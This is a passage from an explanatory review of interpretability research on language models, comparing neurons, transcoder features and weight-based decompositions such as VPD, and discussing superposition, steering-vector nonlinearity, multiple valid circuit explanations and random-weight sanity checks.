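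Neurons and learned directions also overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These copies are a minority of each transcoder's features but are active far more often than the others. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, they account for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity.

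The neuron copies are also the most reproducible features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained one transcoder with about 128,000 features from a different random start, 94 per cent of the neuron copies had a close match in the new version, compared with only about 5 per cent of the other features. A feature that depends on the random start may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

But transcoder features captured some things that neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 76 per cent of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. Copies of neurons are also rare in early layers. So learned directions may be better parts for specific phrases and early processing, and neurons may be better for much of the later processing.

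### How many jobs a neuron has

The two signs of a neuron's activation need separate treatment in current language models. In place of a ReLU, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

activation = σ(*g*) × *u*.

Here σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the sum *g* acts as a gate that lets *u* through or blocks it. The activation can be positive or negative because *u* can, and the two signs tend to occur on different inputs. Cammarata calls these signs the neuron's two poles.

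Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. The corresponding figure in 2023, from a project Cammarata started, was 1.7 per cent. The difference reflects better models, better tools and a different standard. The older figure was based on how well a short text predicted a neuron's activity, while the newer one depends on what the auditors count as one job. Cammarata says that the newer figure also changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and warns against relying on it too heavily.

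Cammarata also has a rival explanation, called recursive generalization, for many neurons that look polysemantic. In this pattern, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Under recursive generalization, the neuron's history explains why these features are grouped together, whereas under superposition a network can group any two features that rarely occur at the same time, so the grouping would reveal almost nothing.

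The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones used coarser categories instead, such as one neuron for all kinds of car where a larger network had several. This could not have happened in the pentagon network, because its five features were independent and so had no common category. Elhage and colleagues also trained other toy models on correlated features, and some of these features merged into a single direction when the models had too few dimensions to represent them separately.

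Cammarata even disputes the example that introduced superposition to the field. In *Zoom In*, a car detector in InceptionV1 appeared to store its signal across several dog neurons in the next layer for later use. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah, now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published example.

Tigges and colleagues tested the case for neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

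Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but that its weaker ones are noticeably more mixed. If the model's computation hardly depends on the weaker activations, much of the observed polysemanticity may matter little to that computation.

Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron they studied and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. This test is fairly easy, since a description of the general topic might be enough to pass it. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Inserting the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablation that could be repaired this way.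 The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Most of the neurons had one computational role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, including a Colorado neuron that also occasionally responds to tornadoes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

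In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons that are still interpretable. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that adjusting individual neurons steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.

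### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues got their sparsity result from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), published under the name inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened to differing degrees in every family of dense models (those without experts).

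| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also qualifies the original figure. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has an extra expert that handles every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of its neurons. Counting those neurons raises the share of neurons they kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them.

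This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, because even if a model uses 286,000 neurons on a token, each could be easy to describe. But using more neurons makes it harder to put the descriptions together. If a researcher had to check how the active neurons interact in pairs, 14,000 neurons would give 98 million pairs and 286,000 would give 41 billion, although many of those pairs presumably do not interact. The dense models' higher shares also mean that more of their weaker activations matter, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found those the hardest to interpret.

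Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may seem specialised partly because the router sends them only a narrow range of tokens. In two such models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they were sent, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead. No one has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

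### Superposition between the layers

Superposition is still needed to explain some parts of the network, despite the neuron studies. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained transformer that is using most of its capacity. One reason is that the residual stream has much more to compress. The version of GPT-2 with 307,000 neurons has a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, and every neuron writes to it. That is 192 neurons for each dimension, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron does only one thing.

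Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical results that give this some support: for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. Superposition may therefore be more efficient for carrying information between layers than for computing with it. Linsefors's remaining reason is that a method for splitting up a network's weights found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

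If this is right, both camps have found real parts. Neurons would be the natural units for the computation inside an MLP layer, and learned directions would be needed to describe what passes between layers. Understanding every neuron would still leave the problem that Turner and colleagues describe. Parts that read from and write to a narrow residual stream can appear connected even when the connection is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

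### Directions that do not add

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the assumption that learned directions combine by addition. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its answers more negative in tone. If directions stand for features and features add, adding two steering vectors should produce both effects.

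Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each worked well for its own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers towards four different tasks depending on its strength, whereas a direction that represented one feature should only produce more or less of the same effect. Other researchers had earlier found something similar in InceptionV1, where scaling up one layer's activations changed their meaning for later layers.

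One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave nonlinearly, so they may not correspond to anything the model uses on its own. Hewitt replies that directions from sparse autoencoders are no more natural, and asks critics to define "natural" precisely. This reply has some force because there is no agreed definition of a feature. But the experiments show that such vectors exist but not how common they are, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

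A network whose features do add can also produce Hewitt's first result. In the pentagon, the directions for features 1 and 3 sum to the direction for feature 2, so steering with both would produce an unrelated third effect. Thresholds can do the same. If a later neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5) and both *a* and *b* start at zero, adding 1 to either alone does nothing, but adding 1 to both activates the neuron. Similarly, if a neuron computes ReLU(*a* − 1.5) and *a* starts at zero, adding 1 to *a* does nothing, but adding 2 activates the neuron. Any network that does more than add up its inputs must contain steps like these.

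When a vector changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, researchers often infer that it represents one separable thing. The experiments weaken that inference, though they do not refute the idea that a model stores features as sums. The inference is no safer for a group of neurons than for a learned direction, so tests such as suppressing the Texas group need support from other evidence, including tests of several changes at once.

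### Whether the parts exist, or only where they are

Much of this dispute takes the existence of parts for granted. Arora and colleagues find circuits as sparse in neurons as in learned features, which shows that neurons are good candidates for the parts, but people who believe in superposition also think that the network has parts. Linsefors's division between neurons and the residual stream, and the discovery that many transcoder features are neurons, likewise bear on where to look for parts rather than on whether they exist.

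The description tests check more directly whether the parts exist, because they could have failed. Tigges and colleagues list three ways this could have happened: single neurons might have had no identifiable role, they might have been strongly active on inputs that no short description covers, or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict anything. A network without describable parts would presumably have failed the tests in at least one of these ways.

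Success with neurons is also stronger evidence that the parts exist in the model than success with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers train the autoencoder to produce sparse units, so some of the order they find may come from that training. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Nobody fits a model's neurons to make them interpretable, so a short description that predicts a neuron's activity reflects something about the model.

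Hewitt's results and the counts from inneratom-ai concern the other two claims, separability and recomposition. If effects do not add, that is a problem for separability, because a researcher cannot study each direction alone and assume that its effect will stay the same when directions are combined. If a large model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token, recomposition requires a great many descriptions to be accurate together. Repairing 73 per cent of the damage from ablating one neuron is impressive, but a model built entirely from simulated neurons would contain all of their errors at once.

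## Splitting the weights themselves into components

Neurons and learned directions both divide up a network's activations. The weights and nonlinear functions compute each set of activations from the previous one. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them does not explain the computations that produced them. Some researchers therefore look for parts in the weights instead.

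*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives a more specific reason. It argues that splitting up one layer's activations in isolation tends to find patterns in the data, which may not be the features that the model's later computations use. Suppose each picture shows a red or blue square or circle, and a layer records which. A sparse autoencoder could learn a dictionary of four entries such as "red square", with one active for each picture, or it could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active. Sparsity favours the first dictionary, but the later layers might respond to colour and shape separately. The activations are the same either way, so looking at them alone cannot show which dictionary matches the model.

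Some readers of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected that researchers can already check a feature by changing it and seeing how the output changes. The Apollo researchers replied that this check uses information about the model's computation, which is what they were recommending. They agreed that their argument was not conclusive.

### Rank-one pieces

Most of a network's weights belong to matrices that turn one list of activations into another. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction *v* and writes a single direction *u*:

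piece × *x* = *u* (*v* · *x*).

The dot product of *v* and the input *x* measures how much of *v* the input contains, and the rank-one matrix *uv*ᵀ outputs *u* scaled by that amount. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but the sum can be written in infinitely many ways.

The two-job network from earlier gives a reason to prefer some sums to others. Its first matrix turns *a* and *b* into *h*₁ = 0.6*a* − 0.8*b* and *h*₂ = 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. We can split this matrix by input, into one piece that reads *a* and writes (0.6, 0.8) and another that reads *b* and writes (−0.8, 0.6). We can also split it by neuron, into one piece that computes *h*₁ and another that computes *h*₂. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, but they differ in how many pieces an input needs.

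| Split | Needed when only *a* is present | Needed when only *b* is present | Needed when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| By input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By neuron | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The split by input needs fewer pieces and matches the network's two jobs. But if *a* and *b* were both present on every input, counting pieces would give no reason to prefer it.

We can also split a matrix into more pieces than it has rows. In the pentagon network, a matrix with two rows stores five features in superposition. If we split it into five pieces, one for each feature, the network needs only one piece to process an input with one feature. In a toy network of this kind, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* found one component for each feature.

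### Three versions of the method

That paper introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Its example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but a single set of weights could still hold it, and removing that set should not change the output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output for a given input, then trained the *k* components with the highest estimates to reproduce the output by themselves. The method recovered the known parts of three toy networks, one of which computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

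In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain that this version was impractical for larger networks because every component took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to choose *k* in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. They switched to rank-one pieces, trained a tiny network for each piece to predict whether an input needs it, and removed the unneeded pieces by random amounts. This recovered the parts of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones.

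Removing pieces at random proved too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition could do well on average even when a deliberate search found combinations of "unneeded" pieces whose removal left the model worse than random guessing. Their 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore includes such a search in training.

### How VPD works

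VPD trains the pieces to meet four criteria.

1. **Faithful to the parameters.** The pieces add up to the network's weights.
2. **Minimal.** Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
3. **Mechanistically faithful.** Every set of pieces that includes the needed ones is enough to produce the output.
4. **Simple.** Each piece involves as little computation as possible.

The training repeats the following steps.

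1. Write each weight matrix as *W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ, where each *uv*ᵀ is a rank-one piece and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. A penalty keeps Δ small.
2. Run the original model on some text and give its activations to a second network. At each token position, this network assigns every piece a causal importance *g*, from 0 for unneeded to 1 for needed.
3. Choose a mask *m* between *g* and 1 for each piece, and multiply the piece by it. A piece with *g* = 1 stays intact, while a piece with *g* = 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.
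4. Run the model with the masked weights *W*′ = *m*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *m*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … and compare its output with the original. (Δ gets a mask too, and always counts as unneeded.)
5. Adjust the pieces and the second network to make the outputs more alike, while penalising high values of *g*.

The comparison in step 4 gives the masked-reconstruction loss:

loss = average over inputs *x* of *D*( *f*(*x* | *W*), *f*(*x* | *W*′) ).

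Here *f*(*x* | *W*) is the model's output for *x* with weights *W*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The loss should be small for every permitted choice of masks. There are infinitely many choices, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random masks and masks from a search that repeatedly adjusts them to make the loss as large as possible.

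Rank-one pieces were not always simple. Some seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activations pointed along the piece's reading direction or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that is slightly larger for one piece used at half of all positions than for two pieces each used at a quarter of them.

The second network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, some 19 times as many as in the matrices it helps to explain. A network that large could compute the answer itself and convey it through its choice of pieces, much as the flexible maps described earlier carried out the algorithm they were supposed to detect. The third criterion is the main safeguard against this.

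### Why every subset has to work

A network's weights can be split into components that give the right outputs but don't reflect how the network computes them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2. Someone could split this weight into three pieces, 2 + 2 − 2, and say that even inputs need only the first, odd inputs need only the second, and no input needs the third. The pieces add up to the original weight, and each input needs only one of them to get the right answer, but the network treats even and odd inputs the same way.

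For the input 4, the second and third pieces cancel, so removing both doesn't change the output. The error appears only when we remove one without the other.

| Pieces kept for the input 4 | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 8 |
| First only | 2 | 8 |
| First and second | 4 | 16 |
| First and third | 0 | 0 |

Under the third criterion, all three pieces count as needed, because neither cancelling piece can be removed without the other. The false split therefore uses three pieces per input when a single piece of 2 would be enough, so the pressure to use few pieces favours the accurate description.

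Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme decomposition in which each training input has its own invented component that reproduces the network's answer to that input. One more component, supposedly never needed, makes the components add up to the network's weights. This decomposition is a lookup table, and someone could build it without studying how the network computes its answers.

The criterion could also let researchers merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole tasks. If one set of pieces explains the output for one input and another set explains the output for a second, the two sets together should produce the right output for both inputs. The false split fails this test too, because its pieces for even and odd numbers multiply by 4 when used together.

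Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. They found a set of only 14 pieces that predicts the bracket when everything else is removed, but the prediction failed completely when they brought back a worst-case combination of the other pieces.

They also removed the pieces that write the output of the second layer's attention at the last position. In the original model, the probability of the bracket fell to 0.015. In a larger circuit, found with a worst-case search, it fell to 0.021 when the pieces outside the circuit were set to their worst-case masks, but stayed close to 1 when those pieces were absent, as if the second layer's attention did not matter. Many earlier circuit studies relied on the simpler test of removing everything outside the circuit, so some of their circuits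 may be missing parts that the model uses.

### Results on a small language model

The model in these experiments has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which contain 28 million of those parameters. The method allowed for up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 of these live pieces at each token position, or 2.1 per cent. That is eight or nine per matrix, while writing out one of these matrices in full can take 768 rank-one pieces.

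Splitting the weights into pieces shortens the description of what happens at one position much more than the description of the whole model. Each piece has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The live pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The 205 pieces for one position contain fewer than 800,000.

Many of the pieces activate on recognisable kinds of text, such as newlines or conjunctions. To test this more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages that activate a piece and one that does not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When the researchers ignored very low importance values, the pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

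To test how well the pieces reproduce the model, they measured its loss on new text, leaving out Δ.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

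A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 means that the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls from 6.7 to 4.9 per cent. A model's loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last few hundredths take most of the computing power. The last column accounts for this by giving the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training after which the original model had the same loss as the decomposed one. With a loss of 2.84, the decomposed model is only as good as the original was 27 per cent of the way through its training.

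Few researchers report this figure. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparison, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Replacing that single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 10 per cent. VPD recovered between 8 and 27 per cent when it removed pieces throughout a whole four-layer model. This looks favourable, but the percentages are comparable only if that model and GPT-4, which differ enormously, used their training compute about equally efficiently.

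How a decomposition achieves its low loss also matters. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could have gotten almost perfect results on the test that keeps only the needed pieces if they had trained for it directly. They chose not to because an invalid decomposition can also score well on that test, as the split into 2 + 2 − 2 does.

It is much harder for a bad decomposition to pass a worst-case search. The table shows how far the model's output moved from the original as the search for harmful masks took more steps.

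| Search steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has reduced pieces labelled as unneeded in a way that makes the model far worse than that.

### How much robustness to demand

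Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to hold under every possible removal of idle pieces. Suppose 10,000 pieces are idle on some input, but each still adds 0.001 or −0.001 to a later value because of superposition. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, which is too small to matter. A search that removes all the negative contributions and keeps the positive ones raises the total to about 5. If the criterion had to hold for every possible removal, thousands of these pieces would count as needed, and no short description would be possible.

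Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish noise that a search exploits on one input from systematic flaws that affect many inputs. To find the systematic flaws, they made the search use the same settings for a batch of 128 passages. The divergence of 40.2 comes from this restricted search, so noise on single inputs can't easily explain it. The search could still have found settings that work only on that batch, because it had tens of thousands of them to adjust. Testing the settings from one batch on another would help show how systematic the flaws are.

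They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest deciding based on how researchers will use the pieces. For instance, someone might remove the pieces that matter for biology to erase a model's knowledge of the subject. The model should then behave as before on other topics. This removal is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, only the model's behavior on that input would get worse.

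This is a sensible standard for editing a model, but it makes faithfulness depend on the intended use. For recomposition, the relevant cases are merged explanations of several inputs. A merged explanation keeps pieces that some of the inputs need and others do not. Merging produces a much narrower set of combinations than a worst-case search covers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest focusing future searches on these combinations, and say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for merging explanations.

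### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders. When they first replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. But the comparison was unfair because they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce the output of each layer.

The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the final output too. Some transcoders were trained on the original model's activations and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. Each kind was then tested on both kinds of activations by measuring how much the loss rose.

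| Method | Tested under its training condition | Tested under the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as little as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | as little as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders did better than VPD in the condition they were trained for and far worse in the other. Transcoders trained with earlier errors had evidently learned to compensate for them, which helps prediction but isn't something the original MLP layers do. VPD's stability across the two conditions is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than its initial lead was, though some of that stability may come from training VPD with many different combinations of pieces removed.

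### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the reading direction of one of these pieces and replaced its writing direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

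Bushnaq and colleagues compared this hand edit with low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, trained to produce a desired change. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They call their example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after noticing that a few pieces seemed to deal only with them.

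Goodfire presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD identifies real computational machinery. The edit supports the description of that one piece, because it had the effect one would predict from the description. It provides little evidence about the other 9,971 live pieces, and the adapters show that people can make a precise change without knowing what the parts are.

### Parts the method was trained to find

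VPD rewards pieces for being simple and rarely needed, and Bushnaq and colleagues assume the network is modular enough for such pieces to exist. Finding them is therefore only weak evidence that the network has separable parts. Goodfire writes that pieces that meet the criteria are "real, computational structure", but the worst-case searches show that VPD's pieces only partly meet the third criterion.

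The remaining error is more informative, because training could have failed to reduce it. If a network had no parts of this kind, VPD would have to mark a large share of the pieces as needed at every position or accept a large loss. In this model it marked few pieces as needed, and the loss rose moderately under random removal. This is some evidence for separability, although the rise in loss was equivalent to undoing most of the model's training. The error doesn't show that the network is inseparable either, since better training might reduce it. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their search for harmful masks as relatively primitive and suspect that much more robust decompositions are possible.

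Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to the method from half to four times the original. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed live (by a slightly different definition of "live"), and the error hardly changed. Transcoders with larger dictionaries, by contrast, used nearly all of the extra entries. So the number of live pieces does not simply reflect how many are available, though it may still depend on the strength of the penalties. Earlier researchers shuffled networks' weights when they looked for clusters, and running VPD on a network shuffled in this way would help show how much of the structure comes from the model.

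One reader of the paper worried that the method relies on each part being needed at only a few token positions, while the circuits most worth understanding might be active at many. In reply, Bushnaq and colleagues pointed to two parts in the second layer that together direct attention to recent tokens. The model needs one at 96.7 per cent of positions and the other at 99.8 per cent, and their effect extends across several attention heads. But the researchers conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position.

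A low loss would also not establish recomposition. The decomposed model still runs its pieces through the original nonlinear functions, so its loss tests how the researchers divided the weights, not whether they understand the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly the pieces influence one another on a given prompt, but point out that nobody could compute the model's output from them. They have only begun to study how pieces combine inside the nonlinear functions. Their early results suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, which would make it more feasible to replace the pieces with descriptions and test whether the model still works.

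## Whether there is one correct decomposition, or none

Researchers have divided the MLP layers of language models into neurons, learned directions and pieces of their weights, with some success each time. A network may have many good decompositions and no single correct one. But all three approaches leave errors, so it may instead have no useful decomposition. Only the second possibility contradicts the claim that a useful decomposition exists, since the first implies that there are several.

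### Many explanations of one tiny network

The flexible maps described earlier can match almost any algorithm to a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested explanations one by one and also found too many that fit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

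The first search tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right answers. The next step was to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

In the second search, they started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They accepted a placement only if every swap of values between runs had the effect that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had placements that passed, 159 in total.

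Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible. Larger networks had more explanations. The median network had 38 of the first type with two neurons in each hidden layer, and about 910,000 with five. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer, which suggests that spare capacity allows more explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

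Part of the excess comes from restricting the labels to logic gates. Suppose a neuron computes *s* = *a* + *b*, and the network's output is ReLU(*s*) − 2 ReLU(*s* − 1), which equals XOR. The neuron's value is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who has to label it as a gate can call it OR by putting the threshold between 0 and 1, or AND by putting it between 1 and 2. Both labels fit the activations, but swapping in values from other runs shows that both are wrong.

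| Swap | Actual output | Expected if *s* means OR | Expected if *s* means AND | Expected if *s* counts the ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* goes from 2 to 1 | Changes from 0 to 1 | No change | Change | Change |
| *s* goes from 1 to 0 | Changes from 1 to 0 | Change | No change | Change |

The 45,543 explanations did not have to pass swaps like these, so a stricter test might eliminate many of them. The 159 placements did pass, but some of them may not conflict. If a network copies a value from one layer to the next, a swap in either layer has the predicted effect, and both placements are right.

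Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since a completely different explanation might be only one node larger. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

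### Feature splitting

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose the size of its dictionary, and the features it learns depend on that choice. In a larger dictionary, one feature often divides into several narrower ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting.

Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 0.2) for "Monday" and (1, −0.2) for "Friday", and the autoencoder can use only one dictionary entry at a time. If the dictionary has one entry, the autoencoder learns the direction (1, 0), which a researcher might name "day of the week", and gets the second number wrong by 0.2 each time. If the dictionary has two entries, it learns a direction for each day and makes no error. The larger dictionary's lower error does not show that the model treats the two days differently.

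Williams and colleagues point out that feature splitting looks like a failure only to someone who expects a single true set of features. A model could use both broad and narrow features, with one later neuron responding to any day of the week and another only to Mondays. But if no later computation distinguishes Monday from Friday, the split reflects a distinction in the text that the model doesn't use. Researchers can test this by replacing the Monday feature with the Friday feature and checking whether anything changes.

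Larger dictionaries split the features found by smaller ones, but they also capture new concepts that those had left in their reconstruction errors, as Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes.

### Features from random weights

Researchers can also find describable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions used the models' weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the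 same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

A language model described each of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens had activated each feature. For the largest model studied, the descriptions worked about as well with random weights as with trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, they worked better with trained weights.

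One explanation Heap and colleagues offer is that random layers largely preserve the structure of their input. A given token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word "the" even if the layers before it are random. An accurate description of that direction would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

Trained networks and networks with random weights did differ on one measure, the number of different tokens that activate a feature. With random weights, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This is expected if those later layers represent more abstract properties.

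Researchers who report that their features are easy to describe should therefore run the same method on a randomised copy of the model and report the difference. The random weights should have the same scale as the trained ones, because randomised copies with matched scale resembled the trained models more than untrained models did. Descriptions of neurons need this control too. The problem affects tests of behaviour less, because a model with random weights cannot do tasks such as naming the capital of Texas.

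In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made parts of the autoencoder random and left the language model unchanged. They fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, fixed the patterns that activate its entries at random values, or forced the directions to stay close to a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing a model's behaviour through its features, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

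Directions that must stay close to their random starting points have more freedom than this suggests. Each needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. Even so, if an autoencoder with these restrictions can match a fully trained one, a good score is weak evidence that the fully trained one has found the model's own features.

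Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth 43 per cent. A correct decomposition existed here, and most of the methods produced a different one that fitted fairly well. So when several decompositions fit a real network, there may still be a correct one that nobody has found.

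### Whether a decomposition can still be wrong

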